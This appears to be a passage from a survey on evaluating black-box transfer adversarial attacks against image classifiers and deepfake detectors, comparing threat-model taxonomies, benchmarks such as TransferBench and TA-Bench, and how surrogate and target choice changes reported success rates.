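The quality of the attacker's data is how much it overlaps, in images or labels, with the distribution from which the target's training data was drawn. Suya and colleagues distinguish no overlap, partial overlap (for example, when the target's developer used some public datasets) and complete overlap. They compare distributions rather than individual files, so an attacker with new photographs from the same source as the target's training set has complete overlap. They also cite evidence that removing a high overlap can greatly reduce an attack's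 success.

The quantity axis separates attackers who have enough data to train a useful model from those who don't. The threshold depends on the application. Suya and colleagues suggest that it could be the amount of data that yields a surrogate whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the target's.

Pretrained models complicate both data axes. An attacker who downloads a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has no images, but the model retains much of the information learned from them. Suya and colleagues treat the availability of such models as a sub-axis. They classify an attack that uses only downloaded models as having zero data, and rate its data quality by how much the downloaded models' training data overlaps with the target's.

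This puts most of the standard transfer literature in a single cell, with no queries, complete overlap and little or no data of the attacker's own. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, the input augmentations and most feature losses belong there, so comparing them is fair in this respect. Generator attacks and attacks that train their own surrogate from scratch don't belong there. Training a generator, for example, takes many images from a suitable distribution. The 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues reports success rates for all of these attacks. Its comparison of IAA with MTA is uneven in how the average treats the surrogate, and also because only MTA needs data to train a network.

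Attacks within that cell can still differ in how many pretrained models they use. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) observes that ensemble attacks usually keep the same models at every iteration, so adding surrogates increases computation. Its Selective Ensemble Attack picks a different small group from a larger pool at each iteration, which lets it draw on the whole pool without increasing the computation per iteration. If it used four models per iteration, comparing it with an attack that uses the same four throughout would equalize computation but not knowledge, unless the second attack could also choose its four from the pool.

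The axes also affect one another. An attacker with enough data can train surrogates, and one with enough queries can obtain a surrogate by model extraction, that is, by training a copy on the target's answers. DisGUIDE, an extraction method that starts without data, needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model. Suya and colleagues define the data axes by what the attacker has at the outset, so what it gains through such methods doesn't count as initial knowledge.

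### Settings with few or no attacks

The four axes give 24 combinations, counting the three levels of answer detail only where the attacker can query the target. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them, including every combination with plentiful data but incomplete overlap. Those combinations are realistic, since an attacker may be able to collect images from the internet without having the target's private training set.

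Only one of the 164 attacks addressed top-k answers explicitly. The restriction hardly matters for untargeted attacks, because most full-score methods need only the score of the correct class, which stays in first place until the attack succeeds. Targeted attacks are harder, because the chosen class may not appear in the returned list, and the attacker then gets no score for it. The existing method, a version of the NES attack, starts from a real image of the chosen class and gradually moves it towards the original image while keeping the chosen class in the list.

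Suya and colleagues applied the same idea to the Square Attack, a score-based method that changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. They allowed the attack 100,000 queries and gave it only the top class and its score. Their version clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score, beat it at most query counts.

A paper comparing only the two top-k attacks would have reported large progress and missed a stronger method that needs less information. The result also suggests that top-k attacks use the scores they receive poorly. At 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeds about 20% of the time and full-score attacks succeed almost always, so top-k attacks should be able to do much better than hard-label ones.

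Zheng and colleagues rank decision-based, score-based and transfer attacks separately in BlackboxBench, which prevents unfair comparisons between these groups. The separate rankings don't show how much an extra resource helps an attack, because measuring that requires running the same attack with and without the resource.

### A published ranking under equal surrogates

Suya and colleagues tested one such unequal comparison directly. In 2020, Yusuke Tashiro and colleagues introduced ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that estimates the target's gradient by querying it along directions taken from the gradients of four surrogate models. They found that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

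Suya and colleagues also gave the Square Attack access to the surrogates. Their baseline, Hybrid-Square, builds an adversarial example on the four surrogates, sends it to the target, and runs the Square Attack if that example fails. With the original paper's experimental set-up, the plain Square Attack reached 100% success with an average of 2,317 queries, ODS-RGF reached 97.7% with 1,242, and Hybrid-Square reached 100% with 117.

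The averages allow a rough estimate of how much work the surrogates did. Suppose a share $s$ of the images transferred at the first attempt, at a cost of one query each, and the others needed as many queries as the Square Attack needs on an average image. Then

$$s \cdot 1 + (1-s) \cdot 2317 \approx 117$$

which gives $s \approx 0.95$. The images that fail to transfer may be harder than average, or the failed attempt may give the Square Attack a useful start, so the true share could be higher or lower. Still, most of the saving probably came from plain transfer.

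This preliminary experiment in one setting overturns the ranking in the original paper, but it doesn't show that surrogate gradients are useless for choosing query directions. The idea behind Hybrid-Square was already available when ODS-RGF appeared, since Suya and colleagues took it from an earlier hybrid attack by the same lead author.

### TransferBench

Brau and colleagues extended this kind of test to a whole family of methods in TransferBench, those that refine an ensemble attack with queries. Brau and colleagues split the problem into two parts. With surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and a weight $w_i$ for each, the attack on the ensemble can be written as

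$$x'(w) = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, \mathcal{L}(f_i(x'), y)$$

and the refinement as

$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \mathcal{L}(f_t(x'(w)), y)$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of allowed weights. The attacker can solve the ensemble problem locally with gradients. The refinement involves the target, whose gradients the attacker doesn't have, so testing each new set of weights costs a query. The hope is that the target's answers will shift weight towards the surrogates that resemble it most.

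Brau and colleagues surveyed eight published methods and found three flaws in the evaluations: the surrogates were too similar to the target, the targets were weak, and nobody had checked whether the queries were necessary. The surrogate pools also ranged from three models to twenty, the latter in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES, 2022).

TransferBench chooses the surrogates for each attack, so a method can't gain from a better choice of models. In the homogeneous scenario, the surrogates come from the target's own model family, and in the heterogeneous scenario, they come from other families. The robust-homogeneous scenario replaces the target with a robust model. The project's website describes 16 attack scenarios across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the paper's abstract counts 17 settings. The benchmark also sets the norm and ε, and it gives every attack the same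 query budget. It reports the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

To test the value of the queries, Brau and colleagues added two kinds of baseline. The query-free methods are ordinary transfer attacks on the ensemble. The naive average keeps the surrogates' weights fixed and queries the target only to check whether the current image works, so comparing against it isolates the effect of using the answers to adjust the weights.

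According to Brau and colleagues' presentation slides, the published methods did worse than the baselines in all the scenarios, and query refinement never improved on the naive average. In their abstract, they describe the benefit of refinement slightly more cautiously, as little or none. Success depended mostly on the pool of surrogates. It was high when they came from the target's family and dropped sharply when they didn't. Robust targets remained an open problem for all the methods.

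Merely checking for success may work so well because it gives the attacker several attempts. An image that fools the target after six steps may no longer fool it after ten, and an attacker who checks along the way can stop at six. Spending the queries on finding better weights is worthwhile only if those weights help more than the extra attempts would. With only a few queries and a few surrogates, the target's responses may carry too little information for that.

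Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogate and target, rather than algorithm design, drives most of the reported gains. The evidence supports this for methods that reweight an ensemble, but it may not hold for the choice of optimisation back-end or for attacks that use queries differently. Hybrid-Square, for example, searches directly on the target after transfer has failed and can use thousands of queries, whereas TransferBench's methods are meant to succeed with a few. The two results are compatible, and in both a simple use of the surrogates beat a more elaborate published one.

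The homogeneous scenario also requires the attacker to know or guess the target's architecture family, because the surrogates come from that family. The taxonomy by Suya and colleagues has no separate axis for this knowledge. A high success rate in this scenario therefore partly reflects how much it helps to identify the family correctly. Most operators don't publish their architectures, and the heterogeneous results are a more realistic guide for an attacker without that information.

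### Mismatched training conditions

In TransferBench, surrogates and targets share a task and dataset even when their architectures differ. An attacker who has to train a surrogate must guess more than the architecture. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) report that when they tried to test large technology companies' commercial services, they did not know the training data, the model, or how many examples of each class the developer had used.

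The DUMB taxonomy covers three things the attacker may not know about the target: its **d**ataset so**u**rce, its **m**odel architecture and the **b**alance of classes in its training data. Each can match or differ between attacker and target, which gives eight cases.

| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same |
| C2 | same | same | different |
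| C3 | same | different | same |
| C4 | same | different | different |
| C5 | different | same | same |
| C6 | different | same | different |
| C7 | different | different | same |
| C8 | different | different | different |

C1 is the best case for the attacker, and Alecci and colleagues treat it as white-box access. In practice an attacker doesn't know which of the other cases applies.

To measure the effect of each mismatch, they trained 72 models on three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They used three architectures and four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. Seven standard attacks and six simple image changes, such as blurring or covering part of the picture with a black square, gave 12,960 tests in total.

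Attacks worked much better when attacker and target shared an architecture (C1, C2, C5 and C6) and nearly failed when they didn't. TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven attacks designed for transfer, was the strongest in most cases. The image changes require no surrogate, so they provide a baseline for an attacker who knows almost nothing. They beat the standard attacks in 79 of 336 comparisons on bicycles and motorbikes, 81 on cats and dogs and 101 on men and women. Most of those wins came where the architectures differed.

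Class balance in the target's training data also affected attack success. On the men-and-women task, TI-FGSM always succeeded against images of the minority class when the target was trained on a 20/80 split, but turning a majority image into a minority one was very hard. This makes sense, since a model trained on four times as many examples of one class tends to predict that class for ambiguous images. In security applications such as malware detection, harmful items are often the minority, and an attacker usually wants the model to classify them as harmless.

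The evidence on dataset sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison shows whether one direction is easier but not how much a mismatch lowers the success rate. It is also puzzling that the significant test result they report is for cats and dogs ($p = 0.01$), where they describe the two distributions of success rates as nearly overlapping, and not for men and women, where they describe them as partly different. The high success rates in C5 and C6 suggest that a different source matters less than a different architecture, at least when both sources are web searches for the same objects.

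The way attack strength was chosen limits comparisons with other work. For each attack, a search picked the setting that fooled the attacker's own model most often while keeping the average structural similarity (SSIM) between original and altered images at 0.4 or higher, where 1 means identical. The search allowed ε values up to 0.3, nearly five times the usual 16/255, and different attacks could end up with different budgets. Differences between the eight cases are therefore more informative than differences between attacks.

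The filter that keeps only images classified correctly before the attack appears to apply to the model on which the attack was built, not to each target, so a target's ordinary errors could count as successes. Alecci and colleagues conclude that less accurate models are more vulnerable, because attacks transferred best on the men-and-women task, where the models were least accurate. Ordinary errors may explain some of that difference, but they can't explain all of it, because TI-FGSM's success rate came close to 100% in four of the eight cases, far above the models' error rates on unaltered images.

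### DUMB on deepfake detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applies the taxonomy to models that classify a face image as genuine or manipulated. It tests five detectors under an L∞ budget of 9/255 with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency content. The classes are kept balanced, which leaves four of the eight cases. The table shows average success rates before adversarial training.

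| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: same model | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3: different model | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5: same model, other dataset | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7: different model, other dataset | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution to do serious damage. The C3 row supports the narrower claim that attacks transfer well between detectors with different architectures and the same training data. The last two rows don't test whether attackers need access to the data distribution.

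In the original DUMB taxonomy, a different dataset source means that the attacker trained the surrogate on different data from the target's. Serrano and colleagues instead trained all the detectors, including the surrogates, on FaceForensics++ and used Celeb-DF-V2 only for test images. In C5, the attacker therefore has the target model itself and attacks it with images from a dataset it wasn't trained on. PGD should still succeed almost every time with that much access, but its success rate drops from 99.6% to 65.1%, and Serrano and colleagues don't explain why. All three attacks also did slightly better in C7 than in C5, although the attacker knows less in C7.

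The detectors' ordinary errors probably account for part of the C5 and C7 rates, because Serrano and colleagues count every altered image that the detector misclassifies. Before any attack, the detectors' average AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine image, was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ but only 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2. On a two-class task, a detector that guessed at random would give an attack a 50% success rate.

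The same problem affects their results for adversarial training. Training on examples from all three attacks and all five detectors reduced the average success rate from 85.7% to 5.2% in C1 and from 68.7% to 6.2% in C3. On Celeb-DF-V2, the rate rose from 53.0% to 57.3% in C5 and from 55.8% to 57.0% in C7. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfit to the adversarial examples they were trained on. But without error rates on the unaltered images, it is unclear whether the detectors are vulnerable to the attacks or just poor at detecting unfamiliar fakes.

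### Assumptions outside the taxonomies

The three schemes overlap surprisingly little, since their designers set out to measure different things.

| Assumption | Suya and colleagues | TransferBench, Brau and colleagues | DUMB, Alecci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | none or interactive | equal budgets, plus query-free baselines | none |
| Detail of answers | three levels | not a variable | not relevant |
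| Source of training data | no, partial or complete overlap | same dataset | same or different image source |
| Amount of data | enough to train a model or not | not a variable | always enough |
| Pretrained surrogates | available or not | supplied by the benchmark | attacker fine-tunes standard models |
| Target's architecture | no axis | same family or others | same or different |
| Class balance | no axis | no axis | four levels |
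| Robustness of the target | no axis | separate scenario | no axis |

Suya and colleagues cover only image classifiers, and say there is little evidence that their findings carry over to areas such as malware detection. Alecci and colleagues caution that results from two-class tasks may not hold for tasks with many classes. For example, an ImageNet target with an unusual class balance has no single majority class to default to.

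None of the three schemes has an axis for the target's preprocessing, though Li and colleagues found that preprocessing changes measured success. An attacker who knows the exact resizing and cropping steps can build them into the attack. Attackers may also differ in whether they know the target's list of labels. A targeted attack must aim for a class the target can return, and an attacker whose surrogate has different classes must match the two lists.

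Knowledge of the target can also enter an evaluation through hyperparameters. Alecci and colleagues chose each attack's strength on the attacker's own model, which someone without queries could do. If researchers instead choose the step size, the number of iterations or the surrogate layer by the success rate on the test targets, the attack benefits from information that a zero-query attacker wouldn't have. Surrogate results are a poor substitute for that information. In a test by Suya and colleagues, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still changing, so the attacker couldn't use the surrogates to decide when to stop. Tuning on one group of models and reporting results on another would keep the comparison within the stated assumptions.

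## Choosing surrogate and target models

An attacker who can't inspect the target must choose a surrogate, and a researcher comparing attacks must choose both surrogates and targets. These choices can change a result as much as a new attack does. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues ran the same back-end from ten surrogates, and the average accuracy left on the targets ranged from 32.74% to 58.62%. The benefit of adding a new method varied almost as widely across surrogates. The skip gradient method (SGM), which gives more weight to gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, lowered accuracy by another 3.7 points with a ResNet-50 surrogate and by 21 points with Swin-B, a vision transformer.

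### TA-Bench's grid of models

Li and colleagues chose five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four vision transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B) and MLP-Mixer-B, which uses neither convolution nor attention. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and a vision transformer cuts it into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. They used each of the ten models in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as targets.

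Li and colleagues tuned each attack's hyperparameters on 500 images outside the test set, but against models from the same ten. As a check, they also attacked seven convolutional networks and eight transformers that they had not used for tuning.

Let $\text{Acc}(s,t)$ be the accuracy of target $t$ on adversarial images built on surrogate $s$, and let $T_s$ be the set of targets for that surrogate. The average accuracy for one surrogate is

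$$\text{AA}(s) = \frac{1}{|T_s|} \sum_{t \in T_s} \text{Acc}(s,t)$$

Three further numbers summarise an attack over the set $S$ of all surrogates:

$$\text{AAA} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{AA}(s), \qquad \text{BAA} = \min_{s \in S} \text{AA}(s), \qquad \text{WAA} = \max_{s \in S} \text{AA}(s)$$

AAA is the mean, BAA the best case and WAA the worst case. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so the best surrogate leaves the targets with the lowest accuracy.

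### How the pair changes the conclusion

With plain I-FGSM, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates, but the targets still had 87.79% accuracy. With the stronger back-end, it came fourth, behind ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B and BEiT-B. Li and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks. As an example, they cite SGM, which reduced target accuracy to 31.97% from ResNet-50 and 28.80% from ViT-B. The advantage is less consistent when accuracy is averaged separately for different groups of targets.

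| Targets | SGM from ResNet-50 | SGM from ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and Inception v3 | 5.3% | 32.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.7% | 25.9% |
| All eight models above | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| All nine targets, as published | 31.97% | 28.80% |

ResNet-50 is a far better surrogate than ViT-B against the older convolutional networks, but far worse against other transformers. The published averages also cover slightly different targets, because each excludes the surrogate itself. ResNet-50's average includes ViT-B, which kept 48.32% accuracy, while ViT-B's average includes ResNet-50, which kept 30.00%. On the eight targets that both surrogates attacked, the gap between their averages shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3.

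On the 15 additional models, more than half of which are transformers, ViT-B's lead grew to ten points, with 39.80% accuracy against 49.87%. The advantage of a transformer surrogate therefore depends partly on the share of transformers among the targets, and no share is neutral. A researcher who tested only on VGG-19 and Inception v3 would have found ResNet-50 better by 27 points.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the surrogate. On the I-FGSM back-end, FIA and NAA, which both use feature losses, rank differently depending on the surrogate. FIA lowered accuracy more than NAA did from ResNet-50 (68.48% against 70.34%) and VGG-19 (71.86% against 78.41%). NAA did better from each of the other eight surrogates, by as much as 16 points from ConvNeXt-B. A paper that used only the two older networks as surrogates would have ranked FIA above NAA.

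Naming the architecture isn't always enough to identify a surrogate. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in training. With the stronger back-end alone, target accuracy was 32.74% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 36.58% with DeiT-B and 33.72% with BEiT-B. Li and colleagues then added SE, an attack that also computes a loss from the transformer's intermediate layers. Accuracy fell to 18.61% with DeiT-B and 24.70% with BEiT-B, but rose to 35.93% with ViT-B. The same pattern appeared on 15 additional targets, so SE's failure on ViT-B was not specific to the first nine. A paper that reports only "a ViT-B/16 surrogate" omits training details that can affect whether an attack appears to work.

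### Attacks that run on only some surrogates

SGM needs skip connections, so it can't run on VGG-19. PNA, which ignores the gradients that pass through a transformer's attention weights, ran on only four of the ten surrogates. Li and colleagues leave the mean over surrogates blank for such attacks but still compare best and worst cases, and they report that PNA had the lowest worst case, 31.50%. PNA's worst case is taken over four transformers, while the back-end's, 58.62%, is taken over all ten surrogates and comes from Inception v3. On PNA's four surrogates, the back-end's worst case is 45.24%.

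The table below gives the accuracy left on the 15 additional targets after the attacks, and shows how much this matters. LinBP is an attack that skips nonlinear layers when computing gradients.

| Attack on the stronger back-end | Surrogates | Mean | Best | Worst | Mean over the four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (back-end alone) | 10 | 52.7% | 42.1% (ViT-B) | 69.7% (Inception v3) | 45.5% |
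| LinBP | 10 | 64.1% | 30.8% (ConvNeXt-B) | 93.9% (EfficientNetV2-M) | 57.9% |
| SGM | 8 | 41.8% | 31.9% (Swin-B) | 61.8% (MLP-Mixer-B) | 37.5% |
| PNA | 4 | 39.8% | 36.0% (Swin-B) | 44.4% (ViT-B) | 39.8% |

PNA has a better mean than SGM when each attack is averaged over all the surrogates it can use, but SGM is better by more than two points on the four surrogates they share. PNA's mean is higher because it excludes weak surrogates such as MLP-Mixer-B. Averaging the difference between two attacks over the surrogate-target pairs on which both ran gives a fair comparison.

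Attacks that retrain the surrogate raise a similar problem, because Li and colleagues ran them only from ResNet-50. MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate into a distribution over networks, left the first nine targets at 27.09% accuracy, a clearly stronger result than SGM from the same network. SGM from Swin-B lowered accuracy further, to 24.27%, but this test doesn't show how MoreBayesian would perform from a transformer.

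### Rank reversals across model families

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) similarly criticized earlier work for mostly testing transfer between convolutional networks. They ran 12 attacks from up to seven surrogates against 18 targets with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The targets were four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and three dynamic networks (which adjust their computation to each image).

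Adversarial examples made with SGM on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 85.4% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 13.4%. LinBP beat SGM on all three other convolutional networks and all four spiking networks, but SGM beat LinBP on all seven transformers. From convolutional surrogates, IR transferred better than MI to convolutional networks and transformers but worse to spiking and dynamic networks.

Yu and colleagues kept only images that all seven surrogates classified correctly, but they did not require the other targets to classify them correctly. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, PGD fooled a spiking version of ResNet-34 on 57.3% of images and an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute the spiking networks' high rates to an inherent weakness, but these networks may have misclassified some of those images before the attack.

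They propose three scores that combine all 18 targets. The first averages the models' outputs and treats the result as a single target. The second counts how many of the 18 models each image fools, and the third gives the share of images that fool all 18.

| Attack and surrogate | Success on the averaged model | Models fooled, out of 18 | Images that fool all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-50 | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
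| LinBP, ResNet-50 | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| SGM, ResNet-50 | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| DI, ViT-B/16 | 36.62% | 9.40 | 5.56% |

LinBP fools more models than SGM, but SGM does much better against the averaged model. The count of models appears to include the surrogate, ResNet-50, since SGM's per-model success rates add up to 7.7 only when ResNet-50 is included.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the low scores that earlier work overestimated transferability. The fall from 85.4% to 13.4% supports this for anyone who took results between convolutional networks as typical of all models. The share of images that fool all 18 models is weaker evidence, because it can't exceed the success rate on the hardest target, and adding another model can't raise it. For SGM, the hardest target was ViT-L/16, at 4.78%. The targets also lean towards convolution, since the spiking and dynamic networks among them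 derive from convolutional ones.

### Similarity that architecture doesn't capture

These results suggest that attacks transfer best between similar models, but similarity is hard to define. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairs of 12 models, three each from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families. Attacks transferred at substantial rates within every family. Between families, the type of building block did not predict transfer well. Attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, which uses convolution, and Swin, which uses attention, possibly because ConvNeXt's designers borrowed ideas from transformers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, Wang and colleagues found that attacks can transfer poorly even between models with identical architectures when only one of them is robust.

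Zheng and colleagues propose a measure called Adversarial Divergence instead. For each model, they estimate the distribution of perturbations that fool it, given the original image, and measure how far apart two models' distributions are. Pairs with low divergence had high transfer rates. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared weaknesses, but the result is partly circular because the measure is already based on which perturbations fool each model. An attacker can't compute it without querying the target, so it is more useful for explaining results or removing near-duplicates from an ensemble than for choosing a surrogate.

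### Matched source-target contrasts

Downloaded models differ in many ways at once. ResNet-50 and ViT-B, for example, differ in size and training as well as architecture, so a comparison between them can't show which difference matters. Researchers can separate these factors by training the models themselves and varying one factor at a time. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) did this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*

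The study used 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. A backbone is the network that a developer adapts to the task, and here three were convolutional and three were transformers. Each was pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition, then trained on one of four types of manipulated image or on all four. Each detector served as a surrogate against the other 59, giving 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. The budget was 8/255 under L∞, and success was measured only on manipulated images that the target had detected before the attack.

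To measure the effect of sharing a backbone, Mamede and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups, called strata, in which everything else stays fixed. In one stratum, for instance, every surrogate has ImageNet pretraining and face-swap training data, and every target has face-recognition pretraining and face-editing data. That stratum holds 36 pairs, six with the same backbone and 30 with different ones. For a characteristic $c$ and a stratum $h$, the contrast is

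$$d_h = \underset{c(s)=c(t)}{\text{mean}}\ \text{ASR}_{s \to t} \; - \; \underset{c(s) \neq c(t)}{\text{mean}}\ \text{ASR}_{s \to t}$$

The estimated effect is the average of $d_h$ over the strata. For the backbone, ten of the 100 possible strata are excluded because the surrogate and target share pretraining and data, so a pair with the same backbone would be the same detector.

The 3,540 pairs are not independent observations, because each detector appears in 118 of them. Mamede and colleagues therefore estimated uncertainty with a jackknife. They removed one detector at a time, along with every pair that contained it, and recalculated the effect. If $\hat\Delta_{(-g)}$ is the estimate without detector $g$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of these $G$ estimates, the standard error is

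$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left(\hat\Delta_{(-g)} - \bar\Delta\right)^2}$$

They compared a version of AutoAttack with CW-EOT, which lowers the detector's average confidence that the image is fake across small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks succeeded against the surrogate itself on more than 99% of images.

| Shared by surrogate and target | Effect on AutoAttack's success rate | Effect on CW-EOT's success rate |
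|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | +3.7 | +7.1 |

All eight effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The broad architecture family, which many papers use to describe similarity, mattered much less than the exact backbone. Pretraining also had a large effect, which helps explain why models with the same architecture can behave so differently as surrogates.

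CW-EOT's average success rate was 12.3 points higher than AutoAttack's, but its lead depends on the surrogate and target. The lead is 8.9 points smaller when they share a backbone and 15.8 points larger when they share training data. Two evaluations could therefore report very different gaps between the same attacks just because one used closely related detectors. CW-EOT's random changes to the image may make its perturbations less specific to one backbone, though Mamede and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

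The detector study also tested for asymmetry by subtracting the success rate from $t$ to $s$ from the rate from $s$ to $t$. Neither attack transferred significantly better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the reverse direction. In TA-Bench, by contrast, SGM from ViT-B left ResNet-50 at 30.00% accuracy, while SGM from ResNet-50 left ViT-B at 48.32%. The tasks and attacks differ, and a single pair can't establish a general rule. The detector study can't rule out asymmetry either, because its 95% interval for the difference under CW-EOT runs from −7.3 to +9.1 points.

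The study trained each of its 60 detectors only once, so it doesn't measure how much transfer varies between runs with the same settings. The detectors pretrained on face recognition were also fairly weak, with an average AUC of 68.8% on the mixed test set, against 81.7% for those pretrained on ImageNet. The effect sizes may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers, but the method would.

The compute needed for a complete grid grows quickly with the number of models. *Defense That Attacks* starts from 72 models, which would give 5,184 surrogate-target pairs, but uses eight surrogates and 16 targets to separate the effects of architecture, training type and model size. All its surrogates are small versions of their families, so the design can test whether attacks transfer from small models to large ones, but not from large to small.

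Regression is another way to separate the factors. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) applied it to attacks on real computer vision platforms and concluded that choosing a suitable attack algorithm was the easiest and most beneficial improvement. Hardly any combination of surrogate dataset, pretraining and depth helped both untargeted and targeted attacks. Brau and colleagues instead attribute most of the gains in TransferBench to the surrogate pool. Both findings can hold, because an attacker facing an unknown platform may have no surrogate close to it, and changing the algorithm is then easier.

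### Which average answers which question

An average over all surrogates estimates how well an attacker would do by picking one at random. In the detector study, this average was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The average depends on the pool, so adding ten unsuitable surrogates would lower it without changing any attack. Picking at random can also be a poor strategy. For one target, Maho showed that almost half of the random choices did worse than an attack using only queries.

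The best surrogate better represents an attacker who has tried several attacks on public models and knows which one usually works. But researchers should choose it on different targets from those used for the final score, because the winner's lead is partly luck. In TA-Bench, SE from DeiT-B was the strongest attack on the first nine targets, leaving them with 18.61% accuracy, just ahead of LinBP from ConvNeXt-B at 18.81%. On the 15 additional targets, SE from DeiT-B left 36.42% accuracy, 5.6 points more than LinBP from ConvNeXt-B at 30.81%.

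An attack's result with its worst surrogate shows how much it depends on a good choice of surrogate, which its mean across surrogates hides. LinBP is excellent with ConvNeXt-B, where it lowers target accuracy to 30.8%, but useless with EfficientNetV2-M, where accuracy is still 93.9%.

A defender has a different question, which is whether any available surrogate would produce a successful image. Mamede and colleagues answer it with an oracle, which counts an image as a success if at least one surrogate and attack fools the target:

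$$\text{OracleASR}_t = \frac{1}{|C_t|} \sum_{i \in C_t} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, s \in S_t,\, a \in A : x_i^{s,a} \text{ fools } t\right]$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of clean images the target classifies correctly, $S_t$ is the set of permitted surrogates and $A$ is the set of attacks. The average rate was 96.4% when any detector except the target could serve as a surrogate. It was still 64.5% with a stricter pool that excluded every detector sharing the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images.

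These rates are upper bounds, because an attacker who can submit only one image wouldn't know which attempt to use. The larger pool gives the attacker 118 attempts per image, and the stricter one gives 60 or 80, depending on the target's training data. The rates still show defenders that a low average success rate is poor evidence of robustness. The oracle rate also rises with the number of surrogates, so oracle rates are comparable only when the pools are the same.

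A developer testing a model before release can choose surrogates deliberately because they have access to the target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends more than two surrogates, with at least one very similar to the target and at least one dissimilar. It measures similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs. A matched design could test whether CKA predicts transfer better than a shared backbone or shared pretraining.

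## Robust models as targets and as surrogates

An attack that transfers well between two standard networks can fail almost completely when the target is adversarially trained, even if the surrogate and target share an architecture. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues ends with a call for tests against stronger defences.

### A standard and a robust ResNet-50

In RobustBlack, Djilani and colleagues ran untargeted attacks under the rules of the RobustBench leaderboard, with its L∞ budget of 4/255 and its 5,000 ImageNet images. They counted any change in the model's answer as a success.

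Nine of the 13 attacks use a single surrogate and no queries to the target. MI, DI, TI, VMI and VNI all build on FGSM. Admix mixes in parts of other images, UAP uses one perturbation for every image, GHOST randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections, and LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects the resulting versions. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries. BASES reweights an ensemble according to the target's outputs, and TREMBA trains a generator on the surrogates and then searches the generator's input space. Square and SignFlip use only queries, up to 1,000 per image.

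The first experiment compares two ResNet-50 targets, one standard and one adversarially trained. The only surrogate is a standard WideResNet-50-2, a wider network of the same design. The table shows success rates for eight of the attacks.

| Attack | Standard target, 4/255 | Robust target, 4/255 | Standard target, 16/255 | Robust target, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
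| MI | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| GHOST | 64.5% | 1.7% | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| VNI | 68.0% | 1.9% | 96.9% | 13.2% |
| DI | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 99.6% | 13.8% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

At 4/255, no attack that relies on surrogates changes more than 4% of the robust model's answers. The Square Attack, which uses the target's scores, changes 16.05% of them.

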